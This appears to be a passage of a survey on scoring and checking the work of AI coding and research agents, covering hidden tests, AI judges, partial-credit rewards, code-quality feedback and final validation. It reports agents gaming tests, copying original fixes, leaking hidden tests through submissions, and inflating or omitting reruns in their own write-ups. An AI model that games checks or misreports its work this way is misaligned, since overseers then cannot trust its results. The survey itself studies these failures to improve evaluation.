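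This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment is small. The SQL task has only 11 hidden tests, so a 26-point improvement is about three more tests passed. A gap can also shrink because the visible score falls. If harder visible tests lower that score from 100% to 80% and the hidden score stays at 65%, the gap drops from 35 points to 15 even though the program hasn't improved.

A new test is still worth adding when it checks something users need, because without it the agent gets no feedback on that requirement. But the company should not assume that the agent will then meet the requirement, or that untested combinations will improve too.

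### Hidden tests and AI judges

Hidden tests added little in EvilGenie, which seems at first to contradict SpecBench's results. Gabor and colleagues took 154 difficult programming-contest problems, hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and let the agents read and edit the rest. They then compared how well the hidden tests and a language model that judged the finished code detected gaming.

On the 145 problems with sound tests, the best judges made almost no mistakes. GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. The hidden tests wrongly flagged four honest programs that were too slow or had missed an unusual case. They also missed three of Claude's programs that used a shortcut to pass every test without solving the general problem.

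These results rest on only 12 confirmed cases of misbehaviour, and people did not review every program the judges cleared. Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues expect judging to be harder in large projects. They point to another benchmark where judges did worse on real software repairs.

The two studies also hid different kinds of tests. EvilGenie hid a random part of the original tests. These can expose a program that has memorised the visible answers, and no hard-coded solution to a problem with sound tests passed all the hidden tests. But if nearly all the tests with large inputs have the answer 0, a program that always returns 0 for large inputs will probably pass the hidden ones too. SpecBench's hidden tests deliberately checked something different from the visible ones, so they could expose programs whose features didn't work together.

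The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* compares a broader range of checks by whether they are practical to run at scale, how much of the user's intention they cover, and how well they withstand an agent that tries to exploit them. Tests are practical to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but "cover only a thin layer of intent". AI judges cover more but are easier to exploit. Human experts do well on both coverage and resistance to exploitation, but nobody can hire enough of them to check every edit.

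The team's own training experiments show that even tests can be quite easy to exploit if the agent can find the answer elsewhere. One of its models passed the tests in about 69% of attempts on three versions of SWE-bench, but 29% of all attempts both passed and used a suspicious method, such as looking up the original repair. The team then trained the model with a monitor that penalised such methods:

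| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model scores about 8 points lower on the test results alone, but 20 points higher if only clean passes count. The monitor also decided which passes were clean, so a pass obtained by cheating it couldn't detect would still count as clean.

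### Turning tests into a number

Using the share of tests passed as a score might combine the advantages of test suites and numerical metrics, since an agent can see progress before every test passes. SpecBench's searches used this score.

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve programming problems, rewarding some for the share of tests passed and others only for passing all of them. The problems, tests and other settings were the same. The main model solved 40.9% of new problems on a single attempt when trained with partial credit and 40.6% when trained without it. A second model solved 44.2% with partial credit and 46.4% without it.

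Partial credit gave the models feedback on more attempts, but that feedback was often wrong. On one problem, the model had to multiply all the numbers in a grid except one. A program that calculated an enormous product and then divided it passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program used a better approach but contained a mistake and passed fewer tests. The first program therefore received more credit, although the second was closer to a correct solution.

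Li and colleagues examined 318 problems for which a language model had produced both nearly correct programs and programs with an unpromising approach. On 36.5% of them, the best unpromising program passed more tests than the best nearly correct one. The exact share is uncertain because they used another language model to sort the programs into the two groups.

Tests also differ in difficulty, so *Beyond Binary* (2026) proposes weighting them differently. Li and colleagues tried weighting tests by difficulty, but it did not clearly help.

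Giving programs credit merely for running can make a test suite less reliable as feedback. *Agnostics* (2025) gave a model a fifth of the full reward if its program ran without an error but produced a wrong answer. The model learned to collect this reward by writing programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed answer such as "0".

These studies trained models, whereas an edit loop changes a program, not the model. But a loop that keeps whichever program passes the most tests would make the same choice between the two grid programs.

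### What nobody has compared directly

No published experiment seems to have given agents the same task once with a numerical metric and once with a test suite. Li and colleagues come closest, but both of their scores came from tests.

SpecBench also reports, in its appendix, an earlier study by the same researchers that used numerical scores on other tasks. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips and could see how fast each one ran by itself. The researchers then measured whether each program also sped up the training of a complete AI model. In 73.8% of cases, the small program got faster but the training did not. On ten algorithm problems, where agents saw their score on a few examples and the researchers tested them on a larger hidden set, the corresponding figure was 46.8%.

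So an agent can make false progress on numerical scores too. These percentages can't be compared with SpecBench's gaps, though, because they measure how often the hidden result failed to improve, while the gaps measure how far the visible and hidden scores differ.

The study also labels every such case as reward hacking, which is too broad. If a small program accounts for 2% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1% of the total. Random variation in timing could easily hide a gain that small, and the study would then label a real improvement as reward hacking.

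A direct comparison would need a task that suits both kinds of feedback. The company could give one group of agents 1,000 labelled messages and an accuracy score, and give another group pass-or-fail tests written by staff. All the agents would start with the same filter and have the same budget, and the company would judge every result on the same hidden mail. It would need several runs in each group and more than one set of tests, or the result might depend mainly on the quality of the tests.

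## Using tests and metrics together, and what to tell the agent

In the sorting task, the company wants a routine that is both correct and fast. It can have the agent keep an edit only if every test passes and the time improves. Or it can combine the test results and the time in a weighted sum and have the agent raise the total.

### Conditions and weighted sums

Suppose the company chooses this sum:

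score = percentage of tests passed − time in milliseconds

As before, merge sort takes 35 ms and passes every test, while quicksort takes 28 ms but fails the test on messages with the same date. Such messages are rare in real inboxes. The company starts with 8 tests and later expands the suite to 200.

| | Score with 8 tests | Score with 200 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Merge sort | 100 − 35 = 65 | 100 − 35 = 65 |
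| Quicksort | 87.5 − 28 = 59.5 | 99.5 − 28 = 71.5 |

The agent keeps merge sort when the suite has 8 tests but switches to quicksort when it has 200, because a failed test then lowers the score by only half a point. The larger suite is more thorough, but it makes the agent more willing to fail a test. Requiring the code to pass every test rules out quicksort in both cases.

The company could give the tests more weight. For a failed test to outweigh any speed-up, it would have to lower the score by more than 35 points, which means multiplying the percentage by more than 70. With that weight, the sum would effectively make passing the tests a condition.

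A condition has drawbacks too. One wrong test blocks every correct program. A routine that passes 199 tests and one that passes 3 also get the same failing result, so the agent can't tell from it whether it is improving until some version passes every test. And if the company sets a condition on a noisy measurement, such as blocking no more than 10 of 500 invoices, it will reject some good filters by chance.

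A weighted sum makes more sense when no program is fully correct yet. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that reconstructs programs from examples of their inputs and outputs. Each program's score is its accuracy, minus 0.1 times a complexity penalty, minus 0.1 times a penalty for copying the examples into the code. However, partial credit can keep an agent from reaching a fully correct program. In preliminary experiments for *COBALT* (2026), models rewarded for their exact share of tests passed learned to keep producing partly correct programs, so the researchers switched to a reward that rises in stages.

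When the starting program already works, a condition is usually the better choice. *FormulaCode* (2026), a benchmark for speeding up large programs, restores the original code if an agent's changes break it, so the agent gets no credit for the speedup. Its instructions ask agents to preserve correctness, but most agents tended to run speed checks more than correctness checks. The company should therefore enforce the condition itself.

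During training, by contrast, correctness can fall even when only correct programs earn a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for correct programs, with larger rewards for faster ones. It wrote correct programs 43.1% of the time, compared with 46.9% when the reward used the same tests but ignored speed. Rewarding speed barely raised the share of programs that were both correct and faster than half of the human solutions, from 20.6% to 21.7%. When they instead rewarded programs for ranking in the fastest 30% of human solutions, that share reached 31.3% with no loss of correctness. In an edit loop, a model that writes more wrong programs wastes attempts, but the correctness requirement still keeps those programs out.

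### From one bit to a diagnosis

What the agent learns about a rejected edit is a separate choice. The company could reject quicksort with any of these messages:

| Feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| One bit | Not accepted. |
| A number | 199 of 200 tests passed, 28 ms. |
| A failing case | Messages A and B have the same date. Expected A, B; got B, A. |
| A diagnosis | The partition step swaps messages with equal dates. Compare their original positions too. |

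With only the first message, the agent has to guess whether the routine was wrong or too slow. The last message contains almost everything the agent needs to fix the routine.

An early comparison suggests that much of the benefit of test feedback comes from knowing that the program is wrong. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) let models revise their programs twice using reliable tests. On a set of basic Python problems with extra tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 77.0% at first, 83.3% after being told only whether its programs passed or failed, and 86.0% after seeing the details of the test results. Current models are much stronger, so the sizes of these gains are mainly of historical interest.

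Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, compared richer kinds of feedback on problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. They trained a model called Arbiter to review a program without access to the official tests or a correct solution. Arbiter can run code and returns up to three things: a verdict, a written diagnosis, and a short program that generates an input it predicts will make the reviewed program fail.

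Two other models then revised the same eight starting programs for each problem, up to eight times each. These are the average best scores out of 100 on the 12 hardest problems:

| Feedback between revisions | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting programs, before revision | 9.5 | 12.8 |
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Official verdict and score | 17.4 | 35.5 |
| Arbiter's verdict and failing input | 13.4 | 35.8 |
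| Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis | 20.1 | 39.1 |
| All three from Arbiter | 19.3 | 38.3 |

The diagnosis led to better scores than the failing input in 10 of 12 comparisons, across both models, three levels of difficulty and two limits on submissions. Adding the failing input to the diagnosis did not consistently help.

This doesn't show that a failed test is less useful than a diagnosis, because the models saw the code that generates the input, whereas a normal test report would include the input itself and the expected and actual outputs. Many reviews also came without a failing input, because Arbiter supplies one only when it predicts a failure that an input can trigger. The comparison with official feedback doesn't count the extra computation that Arbiter's reviews take.

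Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses and judged 83% correct. More than half of the incorrect ones attributed a bug to a program that had full official marks. Automatically testing the suggested failing inputs can help catch these errors. Among programs that compiled, the input broke the program for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses, but for 10.3% of the incorrect or empty ones. In the sorting task, the company could run the suggested inbox through both the new routine and the original slow one, and pass on the diagnosis only if the results differ.

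Deng and colleagues also found that a judge model mostly stopped running checks when they rewarded it only for correct verdicts. It went from about five checks per review to fewer than one, and its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Because 85% of the programs in the training data were wrong, the model could usually earn the reward by answering "wrong". The researchers therefore gave most of the reward for producing an input that breaks the program.

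An agent can also overfit to detailed feedback on a few cases, even when the feedback doesn't give away the answers. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other agents and could test them on visible cases. Eleven of the agents they built from scratch scored at least 90 on those cases but averaged 9.9 on hidden ones. Only one of the eleven had hard-coded the visible cases. More explicit feedback didn't always help. In eight of ten runs with one model, the feedback named a requirement that the program violated, but the agent delivered the program without fixing it.

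As with the spam filter's validation messages, the company can return only a number or one bit for the cases that decide which version wins, and give detailed feedback on the rest. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, agents did no worse with one-bit feedback, though they could still study the training data in detail.

### Feedback on complexity and coverage

An agent can't tell from passing tests whether its code is becoming harder to change. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested whether automatic measurements of the code can help with this. One is cyclomatic complexity, the number of branches in a function (each "if" or loop, for example) plus one. The other is test coverage, meaning which lines of code the tests run.

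The researchers compared five arrangements. After each turn in which the agent changed code, it received one of these:

- no message
- a reminder to write readable, well-tested code, with no measurements
- the reminder and a list of changed functions with a complexity above 6
- the reminder and a count of changed lines that the agent's own tests did not run
- the reminder and both measurements

The reminder-only group matters because any message that interrupts an agent and mentions code quality might change what the agent does. Four models worked under every arrangement, two with open weights (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two proprietary (GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5). They rebuilt 25 Python libraries from their specifications (the Commit0 benchmark), extended 35 programs through three to eight successive sets of requirements (SlopCodeBench), and updated published projects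 to their next release (SWE-EVO). The analysis covers almost 4,600 runs.

The main measure of structure was "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in complicated functions. If function f has complexity c and n lines of code, then

erosion = sum of c × √n over functions with c above 10 ÷ the same sum over all functions

The next table compares agents that received both measurements with agents that received only the reminder. Correctness is the percentage of hidden tests passed, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

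| Benchmark and model | Erosion, reminder only | Change in erosion | Change in correctness, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, DeepSeek | 0.251 | −0.070 | +4.4 (−1.2 to +10.0) |
| Commit0, GLM | 0.231 | −0.096 | +4.7 (−1.6 to +11.0) |
| Commit0, Haiku | 0.122 | −0.054 | −2.3 (−10.2 to +5.6) |
| Commit0, Luna | 0.311 | −0.261 | +3.3 (−4.8 to +11.5) |
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek | 0.430 | −0.433 | −2.4 (−6.1 to +1.2) |
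| SlopCodeBench, GLM | 0.530 | −0.504 | 0.0 (−3.1 to +3.2) |
| SlopCodeBench, Haiku | 0.046 | −0.045 | −5.8 (−15.9 to +4.3) |
| SlopCodeBench, Luna | 0.696 | −0.687 | −2.8 (−6.3 to +0.8) |

(The DeepSeek reduction on SlopCodeBench is larger than its starting figure because the two numbers cover slightly different sets of problems.)

On SlopCodeBench, the feedback removed nearly all erosion. Complexity reports without coverage reports worked about as well there and better on Commit0. On SWE-EVO, the reductions were tiny because most of the code already existed when the agents started. They were statistically clear for only two of the four models. Coverage reports alone did not reduce erosion, and on SlopCodeBench they increased it for three models.

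On SlopCodeBench, the reminder alone cut Haiku's erosion by 0.383, and the complexity reports cut it by only another 0.045. Without the reminder group, the whole drop would have appeared to come from the measurements. The reminder did not mention the limit of 6, so some of the reports' additional effect may come from giving the agent a target rather than from measuring its code.

### Splitting a function without simplifying it

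An agent can reduce erosion by splitting a complex function into smaller ones. Suppose a function has 11 branches, so its complexity is 12. If the agent splits it into three functions with 4, 4 and 3 branches, their complexities are 5, 5 and 4. None exceeds 10, so the function's contribution to erosion drops to zero, but the program still has all 11 branches.

Chapados and colleagues checked for this by "inlining". They counted the code of every function called from only one place as part of the function that calls it, then measured erosion again in both groups' programs. On Commit0, only 3% to 46% of the reduction survived, depending on the model and the reports it received. On SlopCodeBench, 8% to 18% survived for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. So most of the improvement in the score came with splitting code into functions that are called from only one place.

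The agents also simplified some of the logic. On SlopCodeBench, those three models' programs had 14% to 21% fewer branches in total. On Commit0, Luna's had 16% fewer, while DeepSeek's and GLM's hardly changed. Splitting can also be useful in itself, because a short function with a clear name is easier to test. The researchers checked 20 of the largest reductions, and in 17 of them the agent had divided the code into sensible parts. A company that wants less branching should count branches, because erosion falls much more than the number of branches does.

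The experiment detected no effect on correctness for any single model, since every interval in the table includes zero, but it doesn't rule out a small loss on SlopCodeBench. The average across the four models is −1.7 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +0.1. In a joint statistical model of all the test results, the estimated odds of passing a hidden test are 0.82 times the reminder group's, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.96, which excludes 1. For an agent that passed 75% of the tests before, that would mean passing about 71%.

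Some SlopCodeBench runs also produced no result, and the main analysis left them out. Counting them as zero changes the average to −4.0 points, and a less extreme assumption changes it to −2.3. With either change, the interval excludes zero.

The possible loss applies to agents that received both measurements. With complexity reports alone, the average change on SlopCodeBench was +0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +1.8. Complexity reports are also faster to produce, because they only require reading the changed files, while measuring coverage requires rerunning all the agent's tests. On SlopCodeBench, rerunning the tests took 33% to 44% as long as the model's own work. A company trying this for the first time should probably start with complexity.

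### Tests that the agent writes for itself

Many agents write their own tests without being asked, and it's not clear how much this helps. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts to repair real software. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 83.6% of the tasks and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%.

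Those two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions, encouraging some models to write tests and discouraging others. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The test files contained more commands that print values than commands that check them, so the agents seem to have used the tests largely to see what the program was doing. Printing values helps to find a bug, but it doesn't confirm that the repair is right.

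When the agent writes checks, they can repeat its misreading of the task, as Zeng, Liu and Lin noted. If the agent thinks "newest first" means that messages with the same date should also appear in reverse order, it will write a routine that reverses them and a test that requires the reversed order. The test passes, and the agent becomes more confident in a wrong program.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) evaluated five models on three sets of Python problems. They collected programs with hard-to-detect faults and asked the models to write tests. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Models detected about 14% of the faults when they wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, and about 25% when they saw only the task description.

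Asking for more thought or more tests did not close this gap. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was given an extra round of questions to check its work, it wrote almost twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults. Coverage would not have exposed the problem either, because a test can run a faulty line and still expect the wrong answer. In both setups, the tests ran more than 95% of the code on average.

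The agent's own tests are still worth keeping as protection against later edits. If edit 12 handles a missing date correctly and the agent writes a test for it, the test will fail if edit 30 breaks that case. But the company should not require edits to pass such a test until a person or an independent process has checked the test's expected result.

### Independent tests, frozen during the repair

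One such process is to have a separate agent write the test. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that this helps only if the second agent doesn't pick up the first agent's interpretation of the task, for instance by reading its code or explanations. Two agents built on the same model may also misread the task in the same way.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, tested this approach on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench:

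1. A test agent reads the description of the bug and the faulty code, but not any attempted repair, and writes a test.
2. A separate program checks that the test runs and fails on the faulty code. The test agent gets up to five tries.
3. The test is then frozen. A repair agent can change the software but not the test.
4. If a repair fails the test, the repair agent sees the output and can revise up to five times. It can also submit a repair that still fails, if it thinks the test is wrong.
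5. As soon as a repair passes, the process stops, and hidden official tests decide whether the bug is fixed.

In one of their examples, a function was supposed to reject lists, but the first repair checked the input's type only if the input wasn't empty, so an empty list got through. The frozen test exposed this, and the repair agent changed the condition.

The benefit depended on the quality of the tests. Here, a valid test is one that fails on the faulty code and passes on the official repair:

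| Who wrote the test | Valid tests | Bugs fixed by the original repair agent | Bugs fixed by a trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen, untrained | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The official developers | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The repair agents did worse with the untrained model's tests than with no tests. A wrong test can fail a correct repair, and the agent may then change the repair to pass the test. Step 2 doesn't prevent this, because a test with the wrong expected result can also fail on the faulty code.

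The comparison is uneven because the agents with tests had extra chances to revise. But those chances can't fully explain the difference, since agents with weak tests also had them and fixed fewer bugs.

Even good tests may help less when a task has many requirements. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6's tests raised its own success rate only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while official tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that one focused test covers too little of what those tasks require. The process stops once that test passes, so the repair agent would get no feedback on the other requirements. This explanation is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

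### Running the cheap checks first

If an edit must pass every check, the company can reject it at the first failure without running the rest. It can therefore run the fastest checks first and spend most of its time on the few edits that pass them. A weighted sum saves less time, because a good result on a slow check might still make up for a bad result on a fast one.

For 100 edits to the sorting routine, the schedule might look like this (the numbers are invented):

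| Check | Time per edit | Edits checked | Edits rejected | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code runs, and only permitted files changed | 2 seconds | 100 | 10 | 3 minutes |
| The 8 most important tests | 5 seconds | 90 | 30 | 8 minutes |
| One timing, to reject clearly slower versions | 30 seconds | 60 | 40 | 30 minutes |
| All 200 tests | 2 minutes | 20 | 5 | 40 minutes |
| Twenty repeated timings | 10 minutes | 15 | 12 | 2½ hours |

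The total is just under four hours. Running every check on every edit would take 21 hours.

The single timing needs a generous limit, or noise will make the agent discard some real improvements before the repeated timings can confirm them. Test results aren't noisy if the routine behaves consistently, so the agent can reject an edit at the first failure. Running the remaining quick tests before attempting a repair may still help, since two failures can reveal a common cause.

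Complexity reports belong near the top of the list, as advice to the agent rather than a condition. A written diagnosis from another model belongs further down. Deng and colleagues estimate that the text of one review costs from about half a cent with Arbiter to $1.13 with Claude Opus 4.8. At the higher price, the company would probably request a review only when an edit is much faster than the current version but fails a test and the agent can't figure out how to fix the failure.

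## Confirming the result before relying on it

Suppose the spam-filter agent has finished its search, and its best filter sorts 98.5% of the validation messages correctly. The agent picked this filter out of hundreds by that same score, so selection bias has probably made the score too high. Before the filter handles anyone's mail, the company can check it in five steps:

| Check | For the spam filter | What the other checks could miss |
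|---|---|---|
| 1. Score it once on the untouched test set | Use the 1,000 messages that played no part in the search | Gains that come from the particular validation messages |
| 2. Repeat with new seeds | Retrain the filter five times | A gain that came from one lucky training run |
| 3. Inspect the final program | Have staff read the code | A shortcut that also works on the test messages |
| 4. Reproduce it independently | Have a colleague rebuild the filter on a clean computer | A leftover file or an unrecorded step that the result depends on |
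| 5. Try it in use | Let it label two weeks of new mail without blocking any | Changes in the mail, and mistakes that accuracy doesn't capture |

The first two checks run automatically and the other three need people, so this order lets the company drop a bad filter before anyone has spent much time on it. A quick search of the code for stored answers can come before all five, because it doesn't use up any data.

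The second check matters more if the company plans to retrain the filter every month. It can't count on a lucky seed each time, so the average score over several seeds is a better forecast of how the next version will do. If the company plans to use the saved filter, a lucky seed is no problem, because the test score measures that filter.

Inspection matters even when the final tests are supposed to be secret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. A program built with that information could pass them, so checking only the score would miss the problem.

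Vals AI's *rsi index* builds independent reproduction into a compression task. Agents can study the text they have to compress, so they could simply store it somewhere. Vals AI therefore reruns each submission in a clean sandbox, where it must rebuild the text byte for byte. The score counts the size of everything the submission needs, including software packages, so hiding part of the text in a package gains nothing. (A stricter kind of reproduction gives a fresh agent only a short description of the method, as in the 32-token experiments described earlier.)

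During the live trial, the old filter can keep sorting the mail while the new one only records what it would have done. Staff then need to read only the messages that the two filters would sort differently.

### Choosing between finalists

Suppose the company scores three finalists on the test set and picks the best. The test set has helped choose the winner, so it has become a second validation set. If the three filters are equally good and each score has a typical error of 0.5 points, the winner's score will be too high by up to 0.4 points on average. With 20 finalists, the average excess could be up to 0.9 points.

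Choosing this way can still be sensible, since it may well find a better filter. But the company needs messages it didn't use for the choice to estimate how good the winner is, and it needs new ones if it sends the agent back for more edits because of a disappointing test result.

Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, separate the two kinds of scoring in a research system called Arbor. A development evaluator guides the search, and a final evaluator decides what to adopt:

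1. A coordinating agent keeps a tree of hypotheses, with broad ideas near the top and specific edits at the ends of the branches. It picks several edits to test.
2. A separate agent makes each edit in its own copy of the project and scores it with the development evaluator. It can repair its code but can't switch to another hypothesis.
3. The coordinator records the score and the lesson learned, and updates the broader ideas above that edit.
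4. If the best new version also beats the current program on the final evaluator, the coordinator adopts it.

Jin and colleagues compared Arbor with Codex and Claude Code on six tasks, with 48 hours for each attempt. Arbor had the best final score on all six. Two of the tasks were to improve the software around another agent, which then had to solve command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) or find answers on the web (BrowseComp):

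| | Terminal-Bench, development | Terminal-Bench, final | BrowseComp, development | BrowseComp, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 58.3% | 69.8% | 52.5% | 45.3% |
| Codex | 63.9% | 73.6% | 57.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Code | 75.0% | 71.7% | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| Arbor | 72.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 67.7% |

On Terminal-Bench, Claude Code gained 16.7 points on the development tasks but only 1.9 on the final ones. Gains are a better guide than scores here because the starting program already scored higher on the final tasks. Choosing by development score would have meant picking Claude Code's program over Arbor's, which did better on the final tasks. But Arbor's lead was only three of the 53 final tasks, and each score has a typical sampling error of about 6 points.

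Across the six tasks, Arbor tested 249 hypotheses. During development, 61 of them beat the starting program, and Arbor adopted 25 of those 61. Some of the other 36 may have been real improvements that didn't beat the best program at the time.

Arbor's coordinator consults the final evaluator every time it considers adopting a version, and keeps only versions that score higher, so the final scores contain some selection bias. This bias can't explain much of the 22-point gain on BrowseComp, which Jin and colleagues measured on 300 questions, but it could explain a fair part of the lead on Terminal-Bench. AIRA2 avoided the problem with a third set of data, which it used only after choosing the winner.

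The transfer test is cleaner because it used questions that had played no part in the search. Jin and colleagues froze the program that Arbor had developed for BrowseComp and ran it on two other question sets. Accuracy rose from 25.5% to 31.5% on one and from 61% to 69% on the other, though each score in the second comparison had an uncertainty of more than 6 points.

### Validating a batch of edits

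Development feedback doesn't have to include correct answers. In *ENVOPT* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), one agent reorganises the files, databases and tools that a second agent works with, so that the second agent can do its job using fewer resources. For an assistant that answers questions about company messages, the first agent might turn the messages into searchable text files.

The editing agent worked on training tasks without graders, because with graders it could have cut costs by writing down the answers. It kept an edit if the cost fell and it judged that accuracy had not suffered. After each batch of edits, graders on separate validation tasks checked the agent's judgment. If the cost had risen, or accuracy had fallen by more than a set tolerance, the search stopped and went back to the previous version.

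On a set of office tasks called AutomationBench, the first four batches passed, and the search stopped at the fifth, when the validation results began to level off. In the final test, on 200 unseen tasks, the cost of running Claude Haiku 4.5 had fallen from $42.36 to $11.55, and its pass rate had risen from 2.3% to 16.7%. The same changes also helped other models. With Claude Opus 4.8, which had made the edits, the cost fell by 77% and the pass rate rose from 28.5% to 33.3%.

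The edits that looked good in training mostly held up in validation, even though the agent had judged accuracy without any answers to check against. But validation scored each batch of edits as a whole, so a harmful edit could survive if others in the batch made up for it. Two of the other benchmarks had only 19 and 20 validation tasks, so each task was worth about 5 points and small losses of accuracy would be hard to detect.

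### When the agent writes up its own result

Agents increasingly also write the reports on their own work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Their task was to invent a method for post-training, the stage after pretraining, that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

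On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and at similar training times it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, with a gain 2% of SDPO's according to Epoch's full report.

The agents' own accounts were more favourable. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Both agents also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or came from earlier work.

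The signal was partly at fault, because an agent could raise the score by repeating runs or training for longer. When Epoch corrected for both, little or no gain remained. A better signal would have prevented the false gains but would not have given the agents a better method, so their research ability was the main limit. The reporting was a separate failure, since the transcripts show, according to Owen and Bye, that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores.

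Later models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Exposure to the idea helped, but the agents still had trouble implementing it. These results come from one research problem, so they're weak evidence of how agents would do on others.

### Two papers judged by the original authors

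Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model usage, plus computing for experiments. One question was how to control the personality traits of language models, and the other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

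The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults on rented computers, and produced complete papers. People intervened only to repair a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents could get feedback on their drafts from AI reviewers. Their own reviewing agent never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how accurate the AI reviews were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well.

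The agents' main failure was that they responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, never by starting again with a new approach. In the second project, the agent had given up on six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could exist. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents' reporting was better than in Epoch's test. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more attractive. Helper agents made up or misstated results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The agents were less careful in drawing conclusions. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, called it "a huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to the claim that none would work.

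The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than usual. Two papers are also a very small sample. A rerun of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, which makes it less likely that one model or one piece of software caused them. But the results may soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

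### Ten alignment failures with good measures

Agents have done much better on problems that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks to get around a model's refusals).

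For each failure, the agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

and then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the corresponding root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

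To find out whether the improvements went beyond these benchmarks, they used three further tests:

| Test | Did it help to choose the method? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark the agents never saw | No, for this result | The top-scoring method beat the original model on all ten failures |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | No, but the hidden benchmark had chosen the method | The gains carried over |
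| Petri, an automated audit that plays out difficult scenarios over several turns | No, but the hidden benchmark had chosen the method | Better behaviour in almost every comparison |

Chen and colleagues first used the hidden benchmark to test the top method on the leaderboard, then to choose among the leading methods for the other tests. They say it counts as a validation set for the second purpose. They did not use Petri to select anything, so it served as the final test.

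Several benchmarks were apparently necessary. When agents optimised only one, the result did not generalise.

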